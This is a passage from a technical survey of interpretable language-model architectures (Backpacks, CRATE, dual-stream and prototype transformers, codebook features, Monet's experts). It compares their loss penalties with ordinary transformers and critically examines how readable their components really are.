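Hewitt and colleagues tested whether similarity between a Backpack's sense vectors agrees with people's ratings of how similar two words are. On SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs, their best measure had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.49 for the word vectors of GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and 0.48 for those of their own 124-million-parameter transformer. On a set of verbs, the figures were 0.50, 0.37 and 0.36, in the same order. The comparison somewhat favors the Backpack, because a transformer's word vectors are only its first step and later layers do much of the processing of meaning, and because the team reported the best of several measures.

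The senses can also be used to steer text towards a topic. For each of 17 topics, the team raised the weights of the senses most associated with a few topic words, such as "arts" and "culture". A separate classifier judged the topic of the text, and a score called MAUVE measured how closely the text resembled human writing, with 1 as the best value. Without steering, 7.4% of the Backpack's text was on the chosen topic, with a MAUVE score of 0.92. Moderately raising the weights increased the on-topic share to 24.3% and lowered the MAUVE score only slightly, to 0.90. An existing method for steering the ordinary transformer reached 23.9%, but lowered the transformer's MAUVE score from 0.95 to 0.81.

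The most detailed experiment was on gender bias. For many professions, sense 10 encoded a gender stereotype. For "nurse", for example, it raised the probability of "she" and lowered that of "he". The team measured bias by giving the model prompts such as "My CEO said that" and dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1.

| Model | Bias ratio |
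|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction removed from the profession's vector | 6.72 |
| Backpack | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 of the profession removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, sense 10 reduced by the best amount for each profession | 2.16 |

The last edit removed 65% of the Backpack's bias, measured as the excess over 1. The experiment used about 40 professions and a few fixed sentence patterns, and the Backpack was less biased from the start, which the team could not explain. Still, the edit applies to a word in every text, and a designer can calculate its direct effect on any score in advance. In later tests by Skianis and colleagues, edits of this kind changed overall perplexity by less than 0.004. Hewitt and colleagues also edited the senses of "MacBook" so that the model associated it with HP instead of Apple, but their only evidence was samples of text.

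### What the weights leave unexplained

In the largest of these Backpacks, 124 million of the 170 million parameters belong to the transformer that sets the context weights. A researcher can see that the financial sense of "bank" received a weight of 0.1, but not why. If the model infers from a long passage that a speaker is lying, the inference happens inside the transformer, and the researcher can see only its effect on the weights. The transformer is an uninterpreted channel, but a narrower one than a residual stream, because it can affect the output only by setting how much of each fixed vector to add.

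Even this limit may be loose, because each vector in the largest model has 768 numbers and a text of 48 tokens already supplies 768 sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues note that a sufficiently complex weighting network could use enough independent sense vectors as an arbitrary basis, combining them to build almost any output. They give this as a reason Backpacks might be as expressive as transformers. It would also make the meanings of individual senses less informative, since the model could combine senses for purposes unrelated to their individual effects. Softmax weights restrict the combinations because they can't be negative, and the signed version relaxes this.

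The list of contributions can also be long. At the end of a 512-token text, 8,192 sense vectors contribute to the next prediction. Skianis and colleagues took the ten largest contributions to the correct token at each of 300 positions in the original design. Removing them lowered the token's log-probability by 3.5 nats, compared with 0.01 for ten random ones, so the top-ranked senses do affect the prediction. But keeping only those ten lowered it by 1.4 nats, which cuts the probability to about a quarter, so a list short enough to read leaves out much of what produces the prediction.

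A single sense can also mix meanings. Skianis and colleagues found that, in the original design, the two senses most specific to "rock" combined geological terms, such as "shale", with musical ones, such as "punk". In the signed version, one sense covered minerals and another covered music. Hewitt and colleagues think no architecture is inherently interpretable, including the Backpack. They value the design because it guarantees how a sense affects the output.

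### Other languages and larger models

A Backpack depends on tokens having meanings of their own, which is less true in some languages than in English. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained Backpacks on single Chinese characters, many of which form words only in combination. The larger Backpack, with 134 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 9.18, compared with 8.87 for a 104-million-parameter transformer of the same design as its weighting network. The smaller one, with 27 million parameters, reached 16.25, better than the 16.66 of an 18-million-parameter transformer. A line through the two transformers gives a size multiplier of about 0.7 for both Backpacks, so the penalty did not grow with size in this comparison.

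Training was less stable than for the transformers, because nothing normalizes the weighted sum. Editing also became less predictable. Removing one sense from one character in the word for "soldier" cut the word's bias ratio from 58 to 21, but removing it from both characters worked less well.

The largest Backpacks, in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026), have weighting networks of up to 762 million parameters. Cruz and colleagues trained the models on English and adapted them to other languages by aligning the senses of translated sentences. Larger models did better. In Indonesian, perplexity fell from 10.58 with the smallest weighting network to 8.18 with the largest. They did not compare the loss of these models with that of equal-size transformers, so their results don't measure the performance penalty. In a separate test of the adapted models, keeping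 only the strongest sense of each token raised the loss from about 3 nats to almost 9, further evidence that the predictions depend on blending many senses.

Converting an existing transformer into a Backpack would avoid training one from scratch, but Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, found that it made predictions much worse. They converted a 360-million-parameter model in three ways, and its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357. They attribute this to the original model's final vectors, which vary in too many directions for a few dozen senses to reproduce. Thirty-two directions captured only 85% of the variation, and capturing 95% took 287.

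They then left the original model frozen and added the sense sum beside it:

H = B + g · M

B is the original model's final vector, M is the weighted sum of senses, and g is a learned number that starts at zero. Perplexity stayed at 25.09 because the original model still makes most of the prediction through B, which nobody can read. Increasing a well-chosen sense by 20% raised the probability of suitable substitute words by only about 0.1% on average. The senses did carry some information about meaning. They identified the right dictionary sense of a word about 65% of the time, the same as always choosing the first one listed.

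Other projects have used Backpacks to reduce gender bias in search rankings, as in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025), and to edit a larger ordinary model. None of this work shows how much performance the design loses in large models. The largest comparison with an equal-size transformer is the one at 350 million parameters, and both Skianis and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues leave models with billions of parameters as an open question.

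## Transformers derived from a mathematical objective: CRATE

A Backpack changes only the last step of a transformer to make it readable, whereas CRATE (coding rate transformer) is an attempt to explain every layer. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) defines a formula that scores how good a set of token vectors is, then derives each layer as one step toward improving that score.

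CRATE was built for images. Bai and Ma (2024) adapted it into a language model in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, published at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning in 2025. Their model predicts worse than a GPT-2 with the same number of layers, but its neurons score somewhat better on automated readability tests. But a reader can know the purpose of each operation without knowing what the model has learned.

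### What the objective rewards

The objective applies to all the token vectors of one text or image at once, arranged as the columns of a matrix Z. It relies on the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to record a vector to within a precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ · log det(I + d/(Nε²) · ZZᵀ)

N is the number of tokens and d is the length of each vector. The determinant is large when the vectors spread out in many directions and small when they lie along one line, because a set of vectors on one line is easier to describe. Sparse rate reduction, the quantity that CRATE tries to maximize, is:

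R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ · (number of nonzero entries in Z)

Rᶜ is the sum of the tokens' coding rates after they are projected onto each of several small groups of directions. A high R keeps the tokens from all becoming the same. A low Rᶜ means the tokens are easy to describe group by group. The last term, weighted by λ, favors vectors with few nonzero numbers.

Suppose there are four tokens with two numbers each, a precision of 0.5, and two groups of directions, one for each axis:

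| Positions of the tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at (1, 0), two at (0, 1) | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 4 |
| All four at (1, 0) | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 4 |
| Two at (0.71, 0.71), two at (0.71, −0.71) | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 8 |

The second arrangement scores worse because the tokens have collapsed together. The third separates them as well as the first but needs twice as many nonzero numbers, so the first is best. It is also the easiest to read, since each number stands for one kind of token.

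### Attention as a compression step

Maximizing the whole objective at once is hard, so each layer improves the token vectors a little, first on one part of the objective and then on the rest. Ordinary training sets the weights, which stay fixed during these steps.

The first half of a layer lowers Rᶜ by one step of gradient descent. The exact gradient contains a large matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues replace with a softmax over the similarities between tokens. For group k, whose directions are the columns of a matrix U, the result is:

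head(Z) = U · (UᵀZ) · softmax((UᵀZ)ᵀ(UᵀZ))

1. Multiplying by Uᵀ keeps only the part of each token that lies in the group's directions.
2. Multiplying these parts together in pairs measures how similar each token is to every other token. The language model leaves out later tokens.
3. The softmax turns the similarities into weights.
4. Each token receives the weighted average of the parts, and U maps it back to the full vector.

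The layer mixes these averages into the old vectors, so similar tokens move closer together and take less information to describe.

This is an attention layer with one head per group, except that each head's query, key and value all come from the same matrix, whereas an ordinary head uses three. A CRATE head therefore attends most to tokens that resemble the current one in its group's directions. An ordinary head can find a token by one property and copy another, as in the string-closing circuit described earlier, where the head found the opening quote because it was a quote and copied its type.

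### The MLP as sparse coding

The second half of the layer handles the other two terms. The gradient of R also needs a matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues substitute an easier problem. They describe each token vector z as a sum of a few columns of a matrix D, called a dictionary, in amounts a that can't be negative. If the columns are at right angles to each other, this leaves R about the same, so a step only has to make the amounts sparse:

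minimize ½‖z − Da‖² + λ · (sum of the amounts)

A standard method for this problem, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), repeats one update:

new a = ReLU(a + η · Dᵀ(z − Da) − ηλ)

z − Da is the part of the token that the current amounts do not describe. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each column of D matches that part. The step size η sets how far to adjust the amounts, and subtracting ηλ before the ReLU sets small amounts to zero.

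D is square in the image model, but Bai and Ma made it four times as wide so that each layer has as many amounts as a GPT-2 layer has neurons, which makes the two comparable. Their layer starts with every amount at zero, takes two ISTA steps and passes on Da.

This example illustrates the steps with a dictionary whose three columns are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The token equals the first column, η is 0.5 and λ is 0.2.

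| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0 |
| After many steps | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The first step activates neuron 2 because its column is similar to the token. Later steps slowly correct this, but Bai and Ma stop after two steps to save compute, so a neuron can stay active for a token that another neuron describes better. Some columns in their model must overlap, because 3,072 columns of 768 numbers each can't all be at right angles to one another. This overlap also breaks the assumption that let Yu and colleagues leave R out of this half of the layer.

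The first step, starting from zero, is the same as the first half of an MLP with a negative bias, much like the one Jermyn and colleagues used to encourage single-feature neurons. The differences come afterwards:

- The same dictionary reads from the stream and writes to it. An ordinary neuron can detect "Eiffel Tower" and add "Paris". A CRATE neuron writes in the direction it detects.
- In the derived layer, Da replaces the stream instead of adding to it, so nothing reaches the next layer without passing through the neurons.

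### Loss against GPT-2

Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 at the same five depths on text from the Pile, a large public collection, without its copyrighted material. They trained the models with up to six layers on 100 billion tokens and the largest ones on 160 billion.

| Layers | Width | Parameters, GPT-2 | Parameters, CRATE | Loss, GPT-2 | Loss, CRATE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 6.64M | 6.54M | 3.83 | 4.06 | 0.23 |
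| 2 | 128 | 6.83M | 6.64M | 3.23 | 3.55 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 128 | 7.03M | 6.74M | 3.11 | 3.46 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 768 | 81.1M | 55.9M | graph only | graph only | |
| 12 | 768 | 123.6M | 81.2M | graph only | 2.29 | |

The 0.35-nat gap between CRATE and GPT-2 is large, wider than the 0.22 nats of Takahashi and colleagues' 24-layer TopK model, though Bai and Ma describe CRATE's performance as close to GPT-2's at every size. The gap also grew with depth. Bai and Ma acknowledge that CRATE doesn't match GPT-2 and suggest that the sparse-coding block may be the reason. Some of the gap in the largest model may come from slower training, since its loss fell from 2.38 halfway through training to 2.29 at 160 billion tokens and was still falling, while GPT-2's had nearly leveled off.

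Compared by parameter count, CRATE has no penalty at these sizes. It uses fewer matrices per layer, so the two-layer CRATE has the same number of parameters as the one-layer GPT-2, and it predicts better (3.55 against 3.83). The vocabulary matrix holds more than 90% of the parameters in all these small models. Leaving it out and interpolating between the GPT-2 models gives a size multiplier of about 1.4 at two layers and 1.0 at three, which is an unfavorable trend for CRATE.

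Reusing a matrix saves memory but not arithmetic. For each token, a CRATE layer multiplies by its dictionary at least four times, while an ordinary MLP does two matrix multiplications. Overall, a CRATE layer does at least 1.5 times as much multiplication by weight matrices as a GPT-2 layer of the same width. The three-layer CRATE therefore does more than 1.5 times as much of this multiplication in its layers as the two-layer GPT-2 and still predicts worse, so CRATE does have a performance penalty at equal compute.

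### Scaling up the vision models

When Yu and colleagues enlarged the image version of CRATE from 22.8 to 77.6 million parameters, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, rose by only 0.5 points, to 71.3%. An ordinary vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters reached 71.5%. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the sparse-coding block and made three changes to it. They widened the dictionary fourfold, used a second dictionary for writing, and added the block's output to the stream instead of replacing the stream. In a matched comparison, these changes raised accuracy by 5.3, 2.0 and 0.7 points, from 68.5% to 76.5%. The new version, CRATE-α, also improved with size, from 83.2% for the base model to 85.1% for the large one when both used small image patches. It was still less accurate than standard transformers.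 At a different patch size, used for both models, the base CRATE-α reached 81.2% and an ordinary vision transformer 84.0%. A standard transformer also beat the largest CRATE-α.

Yang and colleagues also trained CRATE-α on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. With 120 million parameters it reached a loss of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 3.37 for the original CRATE with 60 million. They completed only 55% of the planned training steps for this CRATE-α, so the gap of 0.29 nats to GPT-2 would probably be smaller after full training, but it is still substantial. If the loss floor were near the 1.86 nats that Madsen and colleagues estimated on other text, the gap would mean a compute multiplier of about 5 with Liu and Gore's exponent and about 13 with an exponent of 0.1.

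### How readable the neurons are

Bai and Ma scored neurons with a procedure from OpenAI researchers, similar to the one Korznikov and colleagues used. It uses the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Mistral describes what a neuron responds to, and Llama uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over neurons. On the scale used here, a perfect description would score 100 and a useless one about 0.

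They tested the neurons in three ways. The "top and random" test uses 64-token excerpts, half chosen because they activate the neuron most strongly and half chosen at random. The "random only" test uses just the random excerpts, so it checks whether the neuron stays inactive when it should. The third test, from Anthropic, uses eight-token excerpts from the neuron's whole range of activation.

| Layers | Top and random: GPT-2 | CRATE | Random only: GPT-2 | CRATE | Short excerpts: GPT-2 | CRATE |
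|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Bai and Ma report an improvement of "up to 103%", which comes from the random-only test at six layers, where the score rises from 3.1 to 6.4. These scores correspond to correlations of 0.03 and 0.06, so the descriptions predict almost nothing about either model's neurons. At 12 layers, CRATE scores 7% and 3% higher on the two tests that include strong activations, but with one layer it scores lower on all three tests.

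CRATE's scores vary less from layer to layer. Two controls suggest that its lead isn't a side effect of weaker performance or smaller size. The 12-layer CRATE's scores did not fall as training reduced its loss, and it beat the six-layer GPT-2, which has the same number of parameters, on all three tests.

The size of CRATE's lead depends on which model is the predictor. For the smaller models, Bai and Ma repeated the top-and-random test with GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions and either Llama 2 7B or the stronger 70B version as the predictor. Switching from 7B to 70B cut CRATE's average lead from 3.4 points to about 0.2 at two layers and from 4.6 to 1.6 at three, but only from 1.9 to 1.7 at six. Bai and Ma conclude that this choice doesn't affect the comparison, which is fair for the direction of the result but not for its size.

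Bai and Ma also trained sparse autoencoders, the post-hoc tool that building sparsity into the model is meant to replace, on each layer of the models with one to three layers. Averaged over those six layers, the scores were approximately:

| Model | Top and random | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-2 with sparse autoencoders | 6 | 16.7 |
| CRATE | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| CRATE with sparse autoencoders | 6.2 | 16.9 |

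CRATE scores higher than the autoencoders on long excerpts but clearly lower on short ones. Bai and Ma explain that about 99% of an autoencoder's activations are zero, which lowers its score on long excerpts, while the short-excerpt test favors sparse activity. Autoencoders also improve GPT-2 more than they improve CRATE, which Bai and Ma take as a sign that CRATE's neurons were closer to ideal to begin with. But with autoencoders, the two models score nearly the same, so someone willing to train them gains little from choosing CRATE.

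Running a model on an autoencoder's output makes its predictions worse, whereas a researcher can change a CRATE neuron directly, without an autoencoder. Bai and Ma list a loss of 3.29 to 3.39 for the three-layer GPT-2 with an autoencoder inserted at one layer. That is still lower than the three-layer CRATE's loss of 3.46, although inserting autoencoders at every layer at once would raise GPT-2's loss further.

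### What "white-box" guarantees

Yu and colleagues argue that the objective, the architecture and the final token vectors are all "fully mathematically interpretable". They checked that trained image models behave as the derivation predicts. In most layers, Rᶜ fell and the vectors became sparser, and models with more layers did better on both. An untrained model did neither very well, so the effect depends on the learned weights. The matrices for different heads pointed in roughly separate directions, as the theory assumes. Designers of an ordinary transformer can't make the same claims about it, because nobody chose what its layers should optimize.

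But the derivation fixes only the form of each operation. It shows that the 3,072 columns in a layer of the larger language models form a dictionary, but not what any column means. Training sets the columns, as in any other transformer. CRATE's layout is better understood than GPT-2's, but its neurons still have to be interpreted post hoc, and Bai and Ma had to use the same automated descriptions for both models. One neuron in the first layer of the three-layer CRATE fires on "overexpressed" and "overexpression" in biomedical papers. Mistral described it as responding to the regulation of mRNA and its role in carbohydrate metabolism. That neuron scored 44, far above average, even though its description is partly wrong.

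The goal of training also differs from the objective behind the layers, sparse rate reduction, because training directly rewards only next-token prediction. Early in training, the language model's activity became sparser from one layer to the next, as intended, but this pattern faded with more training. Bai and Ma suspect that the model was fitting next-token prediction instead. CRATE's neurons are also active more often than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma argue that the comparison is uneven because CRATE's neurons carry the whole stream, while GPT-2's carry only what the MLP adds. That is a reasonable point about the design, but it doesn't make a frequently active neuron easier to describe.

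The trained models also depart from the derivation. Besides the softmax approximation and the overlapping dictionary, Bai and Ma's published code gives attention its own output matrix, whereas the formula reuses U. CRATE-α departs further. Its second dictionary lets a neuron detect one thing and write another, and its added connection lets information bypass the neurons, though Yang and colleagues maintain that it keeps its mathematical interpretability. With one ISTA step instead of two, its sparse-coding block would be an ordinary ReLU MLP with a fixed bias. After the wider dictionary, the changes that improved accuracy made the block more like a standard transformer's.

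## Separated streams, prototypes, codes and narrow experts

CRATE fixes the form of every operation. Another group of designs keeps most ordinary operations but limits what can pass between components, using separate streams, a few shared channels, a fixed list of codes or very small experts. Where researchers measured loss, these restrictions mostly raised it by 0.1 to 0.3 nats. Of the five main examples, only Monet has more than half a billion parameters.

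### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

Attention and the MLPs normally add to the same residual stream, so the total doesn't show what each component supplied. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the stream in two. The token stream starts as the token embeddings and only attention adds to it, while the context stream starts at zero and only the MLPs add to it. The MLPs read the sum of both streams, and attention uses that sum to compute where to attend, but the values it copies between positions come from the token stream alone. In a stricter version, the token stream never changes, so an attention pattern shows which original tokens a position drew on.

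Kerce and Fox also restrict how attention heads exchange information. Each head works on its own slice of the vector, and an ordinary transformer mixes the slices with a large matrix. Their "independent" setting blocks this mixing, while their "Kronecker" setting lets one head's whole slice feed into another's, multiplied by a single number. With eight heads, 64 numbers replace a matrix of 262,144 numbers, and a person can read them as a table of which head feeds which.

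The small models were trained on grade-school teaching materials. The last column is an estimate for six heads and an MLP four times as wide as the stream.

| Exchange between heads | Loss | Gap (nats) | Share of layer weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | | 100% |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 0.06 | 83% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 0.08 | 86% |
| None in attention or MLPs | 2.62 | 0.20 | 31% |

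Kerce and Fox report the Kronecker and fully independent gaps as increases of 2.5% and 8% in loss. They recommend the Kronecker version.

Their baseline already has two streams, so these gaps leave out any increase in loss from separating them. In another set of runs, a single-stream model reached a loss of 2.58 and the two-stream versions 2.66 and 2.67. If the two increases add, the Kronecker model's loss is about 0.15 nats higher than an ordinary transformer's. On an excess loss of 1 nat, that would be a compute multiplier of about 2.3 at Liu and Gore's exponent. The restricted models also have fewer weights, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison, especially the fully independent one. Kerce and Fox did not train a smaller unrestricted model, so the size multiplier is unknown.

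The measurements are not very reliable. The paper gives the model's size as 23 million parameters in one place and 29 million in another. A six-head Kronecker model has a loss of 2.48 in the comparison above but 2.84 in an experiment on the number of heads, although the two models have the same stated vocabulary and training length and almost the same width. That difference of 0.36 is larger than any of the penalties.

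Kerce and Fox use a robustness test as evidence that the models learn discrete, step-by-step algorithms. They multiply the attention scores by up to 16 before the softmax, which pushes nearly all the weight onto one token. They reason that this should break a model that depends on blending many tokens, but not one that picks out particular tokens. None of the models collapsed. At a factor of 16, the loss rose by 0.30 nats with Kronecker exchange, 0.36 with unrestricted exchange and 0.51 with independent attention. These increases are substantial, raising perplexity by 35% in the first case and 67% in the last. The unrestricted model also passed the test, and one of the more restricted models did worst, so the test gives little evidence about whether the restrictions made the model more readable.

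In 48% of cases, one head in the model with independent attention attended most strongly to the word that a pronoun or description referred to. Heads in the unrestricted model did so in 25–30% of cases. Specialized heads are easier to study, but the matrices that determine where each head attends are still dense, and so are the MLPs in the recommended version. A reader can therefore see which heads exchange information without knowing what that information means.

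### Attention through 32 channels

The Prototype Transformer replaces attention altogether. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, published at ICML, keep the rest of a LLaMA-style transformer, the design of Meta's open models. Each layer has 32 learned vectors called prototypes, and each prototype controls one channel through which earlier tokens can affect later ones:

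1. The write gate compares a token's vector with every prototype. A softmax divides the token among the 32 channels according to how well it matches.
2. Each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote to it. A token's weight in the average shrinks by a learned factor β with each step into the past.
3. The read gate compares the current token with the same prototypes and mixes the 32 averages according to the match.

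Suppose β is 0.9 in one channel, and "Maria", "lost" and "her" wrote to it with strengths of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. At the next token, the three words are 3, 2 and 1 steps back, so their weights are 0.8 × 0.9³, 0.1 × 0.9² and 0.6 × 0.9. The channel's average is 48% "Maria", 7% "lost" and 45% "her". At this β, a word's weight halves about every 6.6 tokens.

The running average also makes the design efficient on long texts. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A prototype layer only updates 32 averages per token, so its computation grows in proportion to length.

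Yordanov and colleagues compared it with a LLaMA-style transformer and two other designs whose computation grows in proportion to text length: Mamba, which carries a running state through the text, and DeltaNet, a form of attention that needs less computation. The largest models had 12 layers and were trained on a 250-million-token sample of educational web text. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tests. The Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, are based on a language model's judgments of pairs of generated texts.

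| Model | Perplexity | Loss gap to the transformer (nats) | GLUE | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 0.03 | 68.6 | 1042 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 0.13 | 67.6 | 1021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 0.20 | 64.5 | 962 |

The GLUE gap is widest on sentence similarity (66.2 against 78.3) and nearly disappears on movie-review sentiment (90.0 against 90.8). The Prototype Transformer's lead over the transformer in generated text corresponds to about 57 wins in 100 comparisons.

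Yordanov and colleagues say that the design scales well, because its perplexity was 15.0% above the transformer's in small models and 14.3% above it in large ones, which had twice the width, depth and context length and about 19 times the data. In nats, the gap went from 0.14 to 0.13. But the transformer's own loss fell by more than a nat between the two sizes, so an almost constant gap suggests a growing penalty. Using Liu and Gore's exponent and the floor of 1.86 nats that Madsen and colleagues estimated on other text, the compute multiplier would rise from about 1.4 to 1.7. This estimate is rough, partly because the small models saw the same few documents ten times, and it ignores the prototype model's lower operation count. Mamba's gap to the transformer shrank from 0.09 to 0.03 nats over the same increase in scale.

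Longer contexts widen the gap. When small models were trained on 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 256, the transformer's perplexity fell from 78.7 to 61.9, while the Prototype Transformer's reached only 83.0, a gap of 0.29 nats. Doubling the Prototype Transformer's width lowered its perplexity to 70.2, still worse than the narrower transformer's. Yordanov and colleagues suspect that the 32 averages can't carry all the information in a long text, and expect this to be less of a problem in larger models.

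The computational advantage is also mostly theoretical at these lengths. The transformer trained two to three times as fast on a GPU, because standard software is much better optimized for attention. The Prototype Transformer generated text faster only at 32,000 tokens or more.

### What the prototypes' names rest on

Yordanov and colleagues say that prototypes come to represent "nameable concepts", such as "woman". To test this, they collected the ten text sequences that activated each prototype most strongly and asked GPT-5.1 to name the main theme. GPT-5.1 also scored how distinct that theme was, from 1 to 10, and counted the unrelated themes.

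| Unit | Separation of the main theme | Unrelated themes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features from the transformer (better of two selections) | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads in the transformer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random control | 3.2 | 7.0 |

Prototypes score best, but a typical prototype's ten strongest examples still cover nearly four unrelated themes. The lead over sparse autoencoders is small compared with the variation between units (the standard deviation is about 1.9 for both). The test also covers only strong activations, the same weakness that made Elhage and colleagues doubt their SoLU ratings.

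The team then removed individual prototypes, which barely changed perplexity. In one sentence, blocking writes to a "female" prototype cut the probability of "women" from 3.2% to about 2.7%, a relative drop of 16.6%. This was the largest drop found for that word, and the average was about 3%. Blocking a "male" prototype in the same sentence raised the probability of "women" by 17%, which fits the idea that the two prototypes compete.

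Results for other concepts were less clear. The team trained three models from different random starts and found a prototype for COVID in each. In the first, blocking it changed the probability of "COVID" by less than 3% in either direction. In the third, blocking it lowered the probability by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another. The reported average effect of −4.5% uses the most negative change for each sentence across the models, which makes the effect look more consistent than it was. These results support the claim that prototypes attract related words, but readers cannot reliably predict from a prototype's name what removing it will do.

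Even an accurate name for a channel would describe only the route information takes. The channel's average is a vector of hundreds of numbers, and no one is required to assign them meanings. The MLPs, which are the same as in an ordinary transformer, also remain opaque.

### Activations built from a list of codes

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) restricts what a component can output. It gives the component a list of learned vectors, called codes, and replaces each output with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction. A code is either on or off, which rules out the faint activations that let overlapping features through in SoLU.

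Training starts from an ordinary pretrained model with the codes inserted. Choosing codes is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so gradients go only to the chosen codes. An extra term in the objective keeps the codes close to the activations they replace.

The largest model has 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and was trained further on Wikipedia articles. The size multipliers below come from comparing it with ordinary models of 160 and 410 million parameters that had the same further training, and interpolating between them on the logarithm of size.

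| Where the codes are | Loss | Gap (nats) | Size multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codes | 2.41 | | |
| Attention, 8 codes per head | 2.74 | 0.33 | just under 0.4 |
| Attention, 64 codes per head | 2.55 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| MLPs, 100 codes | 3.03 | 0.62 | well under 0.4 |
| MLPs, 16 groups with 64 codes each | 2.57 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

Tamkin and colleagues describe codebook models as strong language models with the right settings. But the version they analyzed, with eight codes per head, predicts slightly worse than the 160-million-parameter model, which reached a loss of 2.72. In a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, the same setting raised the loss by only 0.09 nats, and using 100 codes in the MLP didn't raise it at all. The experiments differ in text and depth, so they don't establish a trend, and the survey by Gao and colleagues lists behavior at larger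 scales as an open question.

In a controlled experiment, Tamkin and colleagues trained a model with 128 neurons per MLP layer to predict sequences of digits generated by a machine with 100 states. With one active code per component, individual codes came to represent individual states, identifying them with 97% precision, compared with 71% for the best neuron. Swapping one state's codes for another's moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state. But only 64% of the transitions this model generated were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary model. Allowing 128 active codes raised the figure to 96%, but left many more codes to read for every token.

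In the language models, some codes fired on months of the year or names starting with "B". The team also found codes that stayed active throughout texts on one topic, and activated these codes during generation. In the Wikipedia model, replacing one code per head raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%. Codes can therefore steer the output, although topic is an easy property to steer. When only attention has codes, the MLPs and the residual stream are as hard to read as before. A combination of eight codes can also have a meaning that none of them has alone.

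### Why an extra expert is cheaper than extra neurons

Adding neurons to an ordinary MLP takes a lot of compute because each one does arithmetic on every token. If the stream has 768 numbers, one more neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, which adds 1,536 multiplications per token. Even TopK, as described earlier, could avoid only the output half of these multiplications.

A mixture-of-experts layer avoids most of this work by choosing which neurons to run before computing them. A router gives each block of neurons, or expert, one score, and only the *k* highest-scoring experts run. If each expert has eight neurons, adding an expert puts 12,288 more weights into memory. As long as *k* stays the same, the only extra work per token is 768 multiplications for the new score, while eight more ordinary neurons would need 16 times as many. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017)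 describes layers with up to thousands of experts that evaluate only a handful for each example.

Mixtures of experts save arithmetic but not memory. Among the models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), those that use about 82 million parameters per token range from 93 million total parameters, with 8 experts per layer, to 765 million, with 256. According to the same paper, mixtures of experts also overfit more than dense models when training text repeats, so they need enough fresh text to train the extra parameters. With many tiny experts, computing the scores used to choose among them also becomes a large part of the work.

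### Monet's 262,144 experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, published at ICLR, tried to make experts so numerous that each could specialize in one thing. Storing 262,144 separate one-neuron experts for a stream of 2,048 numbers would take about 1.1 billion weights per layer. Monet instead stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and counts every pairing as an expert. The same example then needs only 2.1 million weights. For each of several routing heads, the layer computes:

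output = Σ_j b_j · V_j · ( Σ_i a_i · σ(U_i · x) )

Here U_i is an input half, V_j is an output half, σ is the activation function, and a_i and b_j are the two routing scores. The pair's score is a_i b_j, so the sum over 262,144 pairs splits into two sums over 512. A second version of Monet splits each expert into left and right halves instead of input and output halves.

This trick also limits how independent the experts can be, because each one shares its first half with 511 others and its second half with another 511. Monet runs all the halves on every token and sets the scores of unselected ones to zero, whereas an ordinary mixture skips the experts it doesn't select. Monet's compute should therefore be close to that of a dense model with the same number of weights.

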